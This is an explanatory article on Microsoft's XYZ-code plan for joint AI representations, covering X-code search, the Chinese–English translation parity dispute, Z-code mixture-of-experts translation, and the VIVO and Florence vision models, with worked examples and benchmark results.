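# Xuedong Huang's XYZ-code: Microsoft's plan to join text, the senses and many languages in one AI representation

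## Huang's 2020 proposal and the evidence he gave for it

XYZ-code is a plan for artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Xuedong Huang set out in *A holistic representation toward integrative AI*, a 2020 essay on Microsoft's research blog. The letters stand for three kinds of material: text in a single language (X), sound and images (Y), and text in many languages (Z). Huang proposed that AI models learn from all three together and represent them in one common numerical form, so that what a model learned from one would help it with the others. He presented the plan as a step toward machines that learn and understand more like people do.

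Huang came to the idea from speech recognition. He earned his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and joined Microsoft in 1993 to start its speech technology group. According to the Computer History Museum's *Xuedong Huang*, he led the company's spoken-language work for over a decade. By the time he wrote the essay, he was chief technology officer of Azure AI, the part of Microsoft's cloud business that sells speech, vision and language tools to other companies and supplies them to products such as Office and Teams. In June 2023 he became chief technology officer of the video-meeting company Zoom.

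The proposal relies on representations, a standard technique in AI. A computer cannot compare two words or two pictures directly, so a model turns each into a long list of numbers, called its representation. These numbers work like map coordinates. Training adjusts them until inputs with similar meanings lie close together, so that "car" is near "automobile" and both are far from "soup". A joint representation puts different kinds of input on the same map, so a photograph of a dog, the English word "dog" and the Spanish word *perro* would all lie close together.

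Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns such a map from large, general datasets, before engineers adapt the model to a particular job with far fewer examples. They hope this will allow transfer learning, the use of knowledge from one task, language or kind of input to do better on another. A model that has already learned Spanish needs less Portuguese text to become useful in Portuguese, because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar. Transfer is not guaranteed, and when two tasks have little in common, training on one may not help the model with the other, or may even make it worse at it.

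### X-code and mutual information

Huang's earliest example is X-code, which Microsoft built in 2013 for its search engine, Bing. Search engines have to match a few typed words to pages that may not contain them. X-code represented queries and documents as points in one space, and its training data came from Bing's click log, the record of which result people chose after which query. Huang says the data included 50 billion distinct query-document pairs. In his diagram of the training, the queries and documents start out scattered. The document points move first, then the query points, and related ones end up together.

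The training aimed to maximise mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about one thing by knowing another. For queries Q and documents D the standard definition is:

I(Q; D) = Σ p(q, d) · log₂ [ p(q, d) / ( p(q) · p(d) ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of a query q and a document d. p(q, d) is the share of all clicks that go from q to d, p(q) is the share that start from q, and p(d) is the share that land on d. If queries were unrelated to what people clicked, p(q, d) would equal p(q) · p(d) for every pair, so each logarithm would be zero and so would the total. The total, measured in bits, rises the more a query narrows down which document people click.

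Microsoft put X-code into Bing without publishing its architecture, so the following example uses invented click counts and does not reconstruct the real system.

| Query | Clicks on a page about big cats | Clicks on a car dealer's page |
|---|---|---|
| jaguar habitat | 40 | 10 |
| big cat diet | 40 | 10 |
| jaguar dealer | 10 | 40 |
| used car prices | 10 | 40 |

A very crude model that can give each query one of only two codes might sort the queries by spelling, with one code for the two that contain "jaguar" and the other for the rest. The queries under each code lead to 50 clicks on each page. All four joint shares are 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, so the mutual information is zero and the code is useless for search.

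The model might instead sort by what people want, with one code for the animal queries and one for the car queries. The animal code now leads to 80 clicks on the cat page and 20 on the dealer's, and the car code to the reverse. The joint shares become 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits. That is all the information in the table, so the second sorting loses none. Maximising mutual information pushes a model toward meaning rather than spelling, without labels that identify a jaguar as a cat. A full-scale system would use points in a many-dimensional space instead of two codes, and would have to estimate the sum from samples.

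Huang reports that X-code performed strongly at ranking search results, predicting clicks on advertisements, matching queries with one another and grouping documents, but he gives no figures. He acknowledges that newer language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 had since modernised the approach. X-code is a useful but limited precedent for his larger argument, because it put two different sorts of object, queries and web pages, in a shared space, but both are text.

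### The argument of the essay

Huang draws X, Y and Z as three overlapping circles and describes them as attributes of human cognition. He places Y-code, which trains text together with images or sound, where text overlaps with the senses. His example is an image-captioning system that had just passed the human score on one benchmark. Z-code extends the text circle to families of languages and had already improved Microsoft's translation service. XYZ-code is at the centre, where all three circles meet and where Huang says "magic" happens.

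Huang's stated goal for the centre is "cross-domain transfer learning, spanning modalities and languages", where a modality is a kind of input such as sound or sight. If this succeeded, a model that had learned to describe photographs in English, for instance, could also describe them in Hindi, with few or no Hindi captions to learn from. Huang wants pretrained models whose joint representations support a broad range of later tasks, and he compares this with what people do.

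Huang writes that the joint code is a foundation for human-like learning only if it is "grounded with external knowledge sources" in the tasks that use it. A representation records regularities in its training data, so it may place "Strasbourg" close to "parliament" and still contain no reliable answer to who is speaking there this afternoon. Huang does not name the sources or explain how a model should consult them, but by setting this condition he in effect concedes that the shared space would not be enough by itself.

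His main practical example is the European Parliament, whose members speak 24 official languages. Microsoft was developing a tool to transcribe and translate debates as they happened, which might also learn from human corrections. The example shows why sharing across languages appeals to an engineer. With 24 languages there are 24 × 23 = 552 directions of translation, and few of them have much training text; Maltese into Estonian will never have as much as French into English. The example gives weaker support for merging speech with text, because a speech recogniser could pass its transcript to a separate translation model, and Huang does not explain why a joint representation would do better. A joint model might recover from some of the transcription errors that a separate recogniser would pass on, but this is an empirical question and he offers no comparison.

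The essay ends by comparing XYZ-code to Johannes Gutenberg's metal type, which printers could rearrange into any word. Huang writes that XYZ-code similarly breaks AI abilities into smaller building blocks for people to combine. The comparison fits poorly with the circles, because movable type works by keeping each letter separate and reusable, while a joint representation, where it works, does so because its parts have merged. Huang calls both "integrative AI" and doesn't say whether the integration should happen inside one model or among several.

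### Five parity results as evidence

Huang expects a leap in ability because, he writes, Microsoft systems had matched people on benchmarks in five areas over the preceding five years: conversational speech recognition, machine translation, conversational question answering, reading comprehension and image captioning. The Computer History Museum credits his team with the same five "human parity" milestones. The essay contains no scores for them, and its five supporting links all lead to other Microsoft pages. By 2022, Microsoft's list of five had changed.

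The five results that Huang calls "strong signals" toward learning across senses and languages show that Microsoft could build five good systems. Human parity on a benchmark means that a system scores about as well as people on one set of test items, under one scoring rule. Five such scores do not show that a speech system gets better when it shares a representation with a picture system, and they could as easily be evidence that specialised systems were doing fine without a shared one. Captioning is the exception, because the team trained text and images together, and Huang rightly makes more of it than of the others. The parity list mostly adds prestige, and his better evidence is in the overlaps between pairs of circles, where he can point to gains from sharing.

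Microsoft released its translation data and outside researchers examined it, so the reliability of that result can be judged in some detail.

### The dispute over translation parity

In March 2018 a Microsoft team of 24, including Huang, announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to a machine's translations of a test set and the scores they give to human translations of the same set. A test can find no significant difference because none exists, or because the test was too weak or too easy to reveal one.

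The system benefited from a small joint representation, which has some bearing on Huang's later plan. To clean their training data, the team taught a model to place Chinese and English sentences in one space, then discarded supposed translations whose two halves lay far apart. This scored nearly a point higher on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, than an older way of selecting the same amount of data. The last gain, however, came from combining nine separate models and re-ranking their candidate translations, which raised BLEU from 27.67 for the best single model to 28.42.

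For the human evaluation, the team hired bilingual crowd workers. Each saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a 0-to-100 slider to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The best-known system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, a statistical tie. Microsoft's own public translation service scored 56.0 and Google's 54.1. The human translation scored 0.7 to 2.1 points higher on each of three further random samples of sentences, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hassan and colleagues cautioned that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not apply to other languages or subjects.

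Within months two groups had challenged the design. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters who see one sentence at a time miss mistakes that only a whole article reveals. They had professional translators choose between the human and Combo-6 versions of single sentences and of 55 whole articles. When judging faithfulness to the Chinese, the translators again showed no significant preference on single sentences, choosing the human version 86 times and the machine version 103 times, with 19 draws. On whole articles they significantly preferred the human version, by 104 to 74 with 22 draws. When they judged only the quality of the English, they favoured the human version in both settings, by 99 to 44 for whole articles.

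One article from the test shows why. It was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Combo-6 translated one sentence at a time and called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each name might be acceptable on its own, but together they would leave a reader unsure whether the article was about one app or several.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues found a different fault with the test set. About half of its 2,001 sentences came from English news that human translators had put into Chinese for the annual WMT translation conference, so the machine was translating them back into their original language. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, and the original Chinese in this test set had a vocabulary 13 per cent more varied than the translated Chinese. The group asked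 two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the versions in context, sentence by sentence, across 49 articles. On original Chinese, the human translation scored clearly higher, with 1.939 against 1.199 on a scale derived from the rankings. On text first written in English, the machine scored higher, with 1.059 against 0.772, but the difference was not significant.

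When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings, keeping only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human advantage was significant there too. The professionals saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than the researchers did, and agreed with each other more. The group also found errors in Microsoft's human translations, such as "take a look of", and suspected that the translators were inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output. Either would mean that Microsoft had compared its system with fairly weak human translations.

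Defenders of the 2018 claim have serious answers to its critics. Microsoft's team stated its definition in advance, used the field's standard test set and a standard rating method, hid the human reference translations from the system's developers, and published the data that made the criticism possible. Läubli and colleagues say their study is not a direct replication and does not imply that Microsoft made an error. Their professional raters also could not distinguish human from machine translations when judging the faithfulness of single sentences. Both critical studies were small, and agreement between raters was low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.13 to 0.32 for Läubli's raters and 0.254 for Toral's two professionals.

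Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, accepted much of this defence. They criticised the two reanalyses for using an outdated ranking method and too few judges. But they also found that Microsoft's ratings covered few distinct sentences. Each system received about 1,629 judgments of only 181 translations, 92 of them from text originally written in Chinese. Repeated ratings of the same sentence reveal little about how a system handles other sentences. A small sample makes it easy to miss a real difference, and since parity here meant finding no difference, this weakens the parity claim more than it weakens the case of critics who did find one.

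They then repeated the comparison using only text originally written in Chinese and the rating method Microsoft had favoured. Raters could see the surrounding text, and there were around 900 distinct translations for each version. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 76.5, a significant difference. When raters scored entire documents, the human translation led by 78.9 to 76.0. This difference was not significant, but Graham and colleagues considered the test, with just over a hundred documents, too weak to support a claim of parity. They limited their conclusion to this system and this test, and said it did not show that machine translation in general was worse than human translation.

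Microsoft's system seems to have been far better than the public services of its day, close to professional quality on isolated sentences of Chinese news, but measurably below it on connected text. Huang's essay appeared more than a year after the 2019 rerun, and he listed translation among the five achievements without mentioning the dispute.

The field has since adopted much of what the critics asked for. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes an evaluation with professional annotators and whole documents as source texts. Translation models have also improved so much that ordinary tests barely separate them, so for *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues collected examples on which leading models fail. One is an English sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record; Google Translate, Gemini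 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the nurses as women in Czech. The best model passed about 44 per cent of the evaluation set, against 99 per cent for human translations. Because the contributors chose difficult examples and accepted only those with a passing human translation, these figures show where machines still go wrong but do not estimate everyday quality.

### What Huang left out

Huang describes a text system, a system that joins text and images, and a system for many languages, but he reports no single model that covers X, Y and Z. Even if undisputed, the five parity results would therefore not demonstrate the combination at the centre of his diagram. He also reports no experiment in which adding the third kind of material improved performance on the other two. He sets no date for achieving a combined model and names no result that would count as failure, which makes the plan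 hard to test on its own terms.

He does not discuss risk either. A tool that translates parliamentary debates live could misreport what a legislator said, and Huang mentions human corrections only as something the tool might learn from. He closes by hoping for AI that will "better align with human abilities", by which he means machines that hear, see, read and infer more as people do. The wording may mislead readers who know "alignment" as the field in AI safety concerned with whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend.

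## Z-code translation, 2020 to 2022

Before Z-code, Microsoft used a separate translation model for each direction, so English to French and French to English needed two models. Z-code used one model for a group of languages. An encoder turns a sentence in any of the languages into a representation, and a decoder generates the translation from that representation. A marker attached to the input sets the output language.

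### Sharing across languages and tasks

Every language passes through the same encoder, so what the model learns from one can help with another. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI empowers organizations to serve users in more than 100 languages*, translation to and from Romanian improved when the model also trained on French, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian.

Z-code also shares knowledge between tasks, some of which need no translated text. In masked-word training, for example, the model receives "The ferry leaves the ____ at noon" and has to fill in "harbour". Huang, in the 2020 Microsoft essay, describes this as translation "from the masked language to the original language". The exercise resembles one more language pair, with damaged English as the input and ordinary English as the output.

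A denoising task damages the sentence more than masking does. It may replace several words with a single blank, delete others and shuffle neighbours, leaving something like "Ferry the ____ noon". The model must write out the whole original sentence and so work out how many words the blank stands for. Wang, Zhai and Awadalla (2020), in *Multi-task Learning for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained the encoder alone on masked words, and the encoder and decoder together on denoising. Huang's description therefore fits denoising more literally. Training reduced the simple sum of the model's errors on translation and the two extra tasks.

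Huang wrote that Microsoft aimed to cover about 1,500 low-resource languages, which he defined as those with under 1 million sentences of training data. Many of them have far more ordinary text than translated text. *Scalable and Efficient MoE Training for Multitask Multilingual Models* (Kim, Awan and colleagues, 2021) reports about 0.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Tagalog paired with English, but 556 million tokens of Tagalog by itself. Masking and denoising make the untranslated text usable for training. They help less with Yoruba, for which the team had 3.1 million translated tokens and only 0.86 million untranslated ones.

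Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten languages paired with English. The BLEU scores below compare separate models with shared ones, before and after the extra tasks were added.

| Training | French to English | Turkish to English | Gujarati to English | English to French | English to Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each direction | 36.2 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 36.3 | 13.3 |
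| One model for all ten languages | 34.6 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| One model plus masking and denoising | 36.4 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 33.8 | 17.6 |

Sharing helped Turkish and Gujarati a great deal and made French worse. The extra tasks made up for the French loss when translating into English but barely reduced it when translating from English. They also added 5 million untranslated sentences per language, so part of the gain in the last row comes from having more data. Back-translation, an older technique in which a model translates such sentences to make artificial pairs, did about as well with the same text, scoring 25.5 for Turkish to English. Using both techniques raised the score to 27.6.

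A shared model also needs enough training examples from languages with little text. If examples were sampled in proportion to the data, a language with a thousandth as much text as French would hardly appear. Wang and colleagues instead sampled each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 1/T, and increased T from 1 to 5 during training. At T = 5, French would appear only about four times as often as the smaller language, because the fifth root of 1,000 is about 4.

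### Past 100 languages

In October 2021 Microsoft added 12 languages and dialects to Translator, including Georgian, Tibetan and Uyghur, bringing the total to 103. VentureBeat pointed out that Google Translate had passed 100 in February 2016. Huang presented the steady addition of languages as proof of progress on his larger plan. "This is the capability already in production because of our XYZ-code vision," he told Microsoft's in-house writer.

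Huang credited the whole plan for a result that came from one part of it. Adding Uyghur to a text translator doesn't depend on work in vision or speech, so Microsoft could have done it without the larger plan.

Transfer still did not remove the need for human translations. Microsoft called it "essential" to have documents in the new language with translations into a language the service already supported. For many languages, community volunteers gathered the sentence pairs, consulted elders, and then judged the finished model.

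### Mixture of experts

French had lost quality in the shared model, and a likely reason is that ten languages had to share a limited number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A bigger model has more parameters, but an ordinary "dense" model uses nearly all of them to process each token, so a model ten times the size needs roughly ten times the computation. A mixture of experts avoids most of that added computation.

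Z-code's larger models used a design that Google researchers Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer published in *Switch Transformers* (2021). These translation models are stacks of layers, each containing a feed-forward network, a block that processes each token separately. In every other layer, the design replaces this block with many blocks of the same shape, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to one of them. The router and the experts learn together, without anyone assigning an expert to French or to verbs.

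The router multiplies the token's representation x by a table of learned weights, which gives a score hᵢ for each expert i. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The expert with the largest share processes the token and the others do nothing. The layer's output is that expert's result Eᵢ(x) multiplied by its share:

y = pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Multiplying by the share makes the output depend smoothly on the router's scores, which is what allows training to adjust them.

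Suppose there are four experts and the token "harbour" gets scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1.11 and 0.37, which add up to 11.58. Dividing each by that total gives shares of 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The first expert runs, and the layer multiplies its result by 0.64.

Without constraints, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get more training and are picked even more often. Each expert therefore has a capacity limit. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and no spare capacity, the limit is 250 tokens per expert. If the router sends 400 tokens to the first expert, 150 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged. Routers usually dropped the tokens at the end of a batch, so the ends of sentences got less training. Kim and colleagues dropped tokens at random instead, and the model learned faster.

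A penalty during training also discourages crowding:

penalty = 0.01 · N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average share the router gave it. If four experts each receive 25 per cent of the tokens and the average shares match those fractions, the sum is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 and the penalty is 0.01. If one expert receives 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, again with matching average shares, the sum is 0.52 and the penalty roughly doubles.

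The Z-code model's dimensions show why it could gain so many parameters with little extra computation per token. Each token's representation is 1,024 numbers long and each feed-forward block is 4,096 wide, so one block, or expert, has about 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 = 8.4 million weights, and 64 experts have 537 million. With experts in 18 of the 36 layers, the extra 63 blocks in each of those layers add about 9.5 billion parameters to a base model of 0.7 billion, which gives the 10 billion that Kim and colleagues report. But each token uses only one block in each of those layers, plus a router with 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 weights, which adds less than 1 per cent. By the same arithmetic, 32 experts make a model of about 5.5 billion parameters and 128 make one of about 20 billion.

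In Kim and colleagues' test of 50 languages, separate models for each direction averaged 33.05 BLEU, a dense shared model 32.76, and the 10-billion-parameter model 37.15. Sharing improved the average only when the shared model was larger. Denoising sped up learning and reduced the final translation error in the large model, but did not reduce the final error in the 0.7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues had seen gains from the extra tasks in a dense model with fewer languages, so size is not always necessary, but in Kim and colleagues' test the benefit of sharing depended heavily on it.

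### The March 2022 release

Microsoft began offering these models to customers in March 2022, at first by invitation and only for translating whole documents. Microsoft's *New Z-code Mixture of Experts models improve quality, efficiency in Translator* describes one model that translated ten languages to and from English, which had previously taken 20 models. Microsoft had also trained a research system with 200 billion parameters, but found it too expensive to run as a service. The production models had 5 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the ones they replaced.

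The models were hard to run because a mixture of experts saves computation but not memory. All the experts have to be available, and fetching their weights takes time. Kim, Fahim and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Says Elephants Can't Run* that a straightforward implementation could be up to 30 times slower than a dense model with layers of the same dimensions. Microsoft advertised a speedup of up to 27 times over unoptimised software on graphics chips (GPUs), but much of that probably recovered speed lost to the architecture.

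To achieve this, the engineers grouped tokens by expert, removed sentences from a batch as soon as they were finished, and stored each expert weight in as few as 4 bits, which lowered BLEU by only 0.17 on average. The new system was cheaper than the old small models only with large batches. With batches of 64 sentences, it cost 27 per cent less for a given translation speed, but each batch took 824 milliseconds, compared with 75 for a single sentence on the old system. With batches of 20, it cost about 20 per cent more. Microsoft started with documents because they supply many sentences at once.

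To measure quality, Microsoft commissioned a blind test in which people compared the new models with its existing ones. The average gain was 4 per cent. Translation from English improved by 3.2 per cent into French, 5.8 into Turkish, 9.3 into Arabic and 15 into Slovenian, and translation from Japanese into English improved by 7.6. These five examples average about 8 per cent, twice the overall figure, so they overstate the typical gain. Microsoft did not disclose how many people rated the translations, how many sentences they saw, what scale the percentages refer to or whether the differences were statistically significant. Outsiders could not check this result the way they had checked the 2018 parity claim.

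Microsoft added that larger research models could translate directly among 101 languages, in about 10,000 directions, without going through English. It did not name the models. The closest published match is a dense, 1-billion-parameter system that won a multilingual contest at the 2021 WMT conference. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Multilingual Machine Translation Systems from Microsoft for WMT21 Shared Task*. The system averaged 14.65 BLEU when it translated directly in every direction. The team entered a version that went through English in nearly 30 per cent of directions, wherever that had worked better in trials, and this raised the average to 17.70. Both averages were a large improvement on the 7.86 scored by M2M, an earlier public model, but they were still low enough that many of the 10,000 directions were probably of little practical use.

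Direct translation improved with more training aimed at it. In *Building Multilingual Machine Translation Systems That Serve Arbitrary X-Y Translations*, Eriguchi, Xie and colleagues (2022) pretrained a shared model and then adapted it to particular translation directions. X and Y here stand for any two languages, not Huang's categories. The adapted model beat translation through English in most of those directions, by an average of 4.1 BLEU.

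Huang also argued for the release on grounds of fairness. The 107 languages that Translator then supported might be enough for the Olympics or the United Nations, he said, "but there are 7,000 languages spoken around the world", and small communities were still without a service. He argued that sharing knowledge between languages would keep good translation from being limited to languages with plenty of data. Kim and colleagues' results give him some support, since the languages with the least data gained the most from the larger model. Still, Translator covered only about 1.5 per cent of the world's languages, and most of the rest have little text for a model to learn from.

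### Evidence for Huang's thesis

Z-code provides good evidence that knowledge can pass between languages. The clearest comes from XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kim and colleagues adapted their 10-billion-parameter model to the test with English examples only, and it was right 80.3 per cent of the time across the test languages, where guessing would score about 33 per cent. Adding translations of the examples into those languages raised the score only to 82.8 per cent, so the model had carried nearly all of the skill over from English.

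The translation gains are harder to interpret. Turkish is unrelated to the other nine languages in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so it cannot have benefited from close relatives as Romanian did. Yet when the languages shared a model, the Turkish score rose by 6.2 points for translation into English and 2.4 points for translation from English. A model that translates ten languages into English gets ten times the training in writing English, which may explain some of the apparent transfer between languages. The 2022 product test cannot isolate this effect because Microsoft changed the models' size, design and number of languages at once.

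All of these results came from text, so they don't test transfer between the senses, the more ambitious half of Huang's thesis. Success with languages is weak evidence that transfer would work with pictures and sound, because French and Romanian are closely related, while a photograph and its caption share only their subject.

### Azure Translator in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's translation service now offers general-purpose language models alongside its specialised ones. In a preview in late 2025, customers could choose between neural machine translation, the specialised type that includes Z-code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) made the choice generally available in June 2026, and customers can choose separately for each request. Neural machine translation is still the default, and GPT-5.4 is one of the alternatives, according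 to Microsoft's documentation (2026).

Microsoft recommends the specialised models for speed and the language models where fluency or context matters more. Customers can also ask a language model for a formal or informal tone, specify gender, or supply sample translations for it to imitate. Document translation, the first Translator feature to use the mixture-of-experts models, also gained language models in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Expanding the Reach of Document Translation* (2026). The service supports 135 languages, up from 107 when Huang spoke of the world's 7,000 languages. Microsoft's release notes for 2025 and 2026 do not mention Z-code, so it is unclear whether the default models still derive from it.

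## Florence vision models and the KEAR question-answering system, 2020 to 2023

Huang's main example of Y-code was VIVO (short for "visual vocabulary"), an image-captioning system that Microsoft announced in October 2020. VIVO had to describe objects that rarely or never appeared in its example captions, so, unlike Z-code, it could show whether knowledge passes between pictures and words.

### VIVO and the nocaps benchmark

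Photographs with single-word tags such as "person" or "accordion" are far easier to get than captioned ones, because someone has to write each caption. *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020) therefore split training into two stages. The first used 1.7 million images with tags from about 6,400 categories. Some of each image's tags were hidden, and the model had to predict them from the remaining tags and from features of regions in the picture. This brought the numbers representing a region that showed an accordion close to those representing the word "accordion".

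Tags have no order, so if training hides "dog" and "cat", it should not matter which one the model predicts first. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.2 for the first blank, and "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.3 for the second. The error for each match is 1 minus its probability. Matching "dog" to the first blank and "cat" to the second gives a total error of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, while the reverse gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training uses the matching with the lower total to correct the model.

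According to Microsoft, Huang compared the first stage to a picture book that prints the word "apple" under a picture of an apple. The second stage taught the model to write sentences, using 118,000 images with five captions each. These captions never mentioned accordions, but they described people holding things, so the model could use the word it had learned in the first stage to write "a person holding an accordion".

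In an experiment using a tenth of the tagged images, the model's score for describing unfamiliar objects was 69.6 without the first stage and 77.8 with it. Huang's essay did not include this kind of comparison.

Those scores come from *nocaps* (Agrawal, Desai and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark built around nearly 400 kinds of object that are rare or absent in the standard training captions. Crowd workers wrote 11 captions for each image. One, picked at random, served as the human entry, and the other ten were the references. The two main metrics are CIDEr, which rewards words and short phrases that also occur in the references, especially distinctive ones, and SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships that the captions mention.

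| Test images | VIVO, CIDEr | People, CIDEr | VIVO, SPICE | People, SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.6 | 85.3 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Familiar objects only | 89.0 | 80.6 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Familiar and new objects | 87.8 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| New objects only | 80.1 | 91.6 | 11.1 | 14.2 |

Microsoft's claim to have surpassed people rests on the overall CIDEr score. People had higher SPICE scores in every group. They also scored 11.5 points higher on CIDEr for images containing only new objects, the hardest case of the problem VIVO was meant to solve.

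CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with what ten crowd workers wrote. A person who mentions a detail the others missed, or uses unusual phrasing, scores lower. A model trained on many thousands of captions learns the usual phrasing. On COCO, an older benchmark, Agrawal and colleagues list an ordinary captioning model at 116.2 and people at 85.4, though on different sets of images. The last step of VIVO's training also rewarded the model for its score on a captioning metric. This raised its CIDEr on the validation images from 85.3 to 88.3, past the human score of 87.1.

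The human writers did have one advantage over VIVO, because Agrawal and colleagues showed them the correct names of the objects in each picture, while VIVO had to identify the objects itself. The researchers added the names after a worker in a pilot called a red panda "a brown rodent".

Even so, the nocaps scores do not justify Microsoft's statement that the captions were often "more accurate than the descriptions people write". The benchmark scores captions automatically, and no one judges which description is better. This matters because Microsoft was adding the model to Seeing AI, an app for blind people, who cannot check a caption against the picture. Microsoft warned that the system would not be right every time.

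VIVO soon lost its lead. *NOC-REK* (2022) describes a method that looks up object names in an outside vocabulary. The method had passed VIVO on the nocaps leaderboard by October 2021.

### How Florence learned from images and text

VIVO was an early result of Project Florence, which Microsoft started in May 2020 to build a general vision model. *Florence* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents that model. Huang was a co-author, and the paper calls the work a step toward XYZ-code. Earlier models such as OpenAI's CLIP could match a whole image to text, but were not designed to locate objects or follow events in a video. Florence was meant to extend this ability from scenes to the objects in them, from still images to video, and from colour images to other inputs, such as captions and depth.

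Florence has an image encoder with 637 million parameters and a text encoder with 256 million. Both produce representations of the same length. Contrastive learning then adjusts both encoders so that an image lands near its own caption and far from the others in the same batch. The quantity that training reduces has two halves:

L = L(image→text) + L(text→image)

L(image→text) = − Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) · Σₖ log [ exp(τ uᵢ·vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(τ uᵢ·vⱼ) ]

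Here uᵢ represents image i and vⱼ represents text j. Both are scaled to length 1, so uᵢ·vⱼ is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. P(i) is the set of texts in the batch that match image i, |P(i)| is the number of texts in that set, and k runs over them. The learned number τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction inside the logarithm is matching text k's share of the total when image i is compared with every text in the batch. The other half swaps the roles of images and texts.

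CLIP's version assumes that each image has exactly one correct caption. In Florence's data, 350 million of the 900 million pairs had a caption that also belonged to another image, so CLIP's version would sometimes treat a correct caption as a mismatch. Florence counts all pairs with the same original caption as matches.

Suppose a batch has three image-caption pairs. Two of the images show a spaniel and a terrier, both captioned "dog", and the third shows a teapot. Yuan and colleagues expanded very short captions with randomly chosen templates, so the two dog captions may differ in wording. The similarities below are invented.

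| Image | "A photo of the dog" | "A cropped photo of dog" | "A red teapot on a shelf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Terrier | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Teapot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With τ = 10, the exponentials for the spaniel are e⁴ = 54.6, e³ = 20.1 and e¹ = 2.7, which add up to 77.4. The shares are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Both dog captions are correct, so the spaniel's term is −½ (log 0.705 + log 0.260) = 0.85. The terrier's term is the same. The teapot's own caption has a share of 0.909, so the teapot's term is 0.09. The three terms add up to about 1.79. The table is symmetric, so the text-to-image half is also 1.79 and the total is about 3.59.

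If training raises the spaniel's similarity to the second dog caption from 0.3 to 0.4, the spaniel's term falls from 0.85 to 0.72. CLIP's rule would count only the first caption as correct, so the same change would raise the term from 0.35 to 0.72. Training under CLIP's rule would therefore tend to lower the spaniel's similarity to a caption that describes it correctly.

Microsoft filtered about 3 billion web images down to 900 million image-text pairs and trained Florence on them for 10 days, using 512 GPUs and batches of 24,576 pairs. Captions generated from templates are less informative than real ones and made the model worse at image search, so Microsoft left them out of the later part of training.

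### Adapters for objects, video and questions

The trained encoders can match an image with a text but cannot draw a box around a dog, so Yuan and colleagues added a separate component, called an adapter, for each new kind of task.

The detection adapter takes the image encoder's output at several scales, since a nearby car looks much larger than a distant one. It weighs the scales first, then positions in the picture, then types of visual feature, because weighing all three at once would take far more computation. Microsoft trained it on about 9 million images with 33 million boxes marking objects, some of them drawn by software.

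For video, the team changed Florence's image encoder as little as possible. The encoder's first layer applies a small grid of weights to each patch of a picture. The video version copies that grid once for each frame and divides the weights by the number of frames. With two frames, each weight is half its original value, so two identical frames produce the same output as the single image. This lets the model start video training with what it learned from photographs.

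The question-answering adapter lets image and text features influence each other through several layers. It keeps Florence's image encoder but replaces its text encoder with RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had trained separately. Yuan and colleagues trained the combined model on 14 million images with 20 million captions, and then on questions about pictures.

### Florence's results

Florence set records on most of 44 benchmarks. The table compares it with the best competing model Yuan and colleagues list for each task.

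| Task | Florence | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs without training on them | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs after training on them | 90.05% | 90.88% |
| Detecting objects in COCO photographs (average precision) | 62.4 | 61.3 |
| Answering questions about images (VQA) | 80.36% | 80.34% |
| Recognising actions in video (Kinetics-600) | 87.8% | 86.3% |
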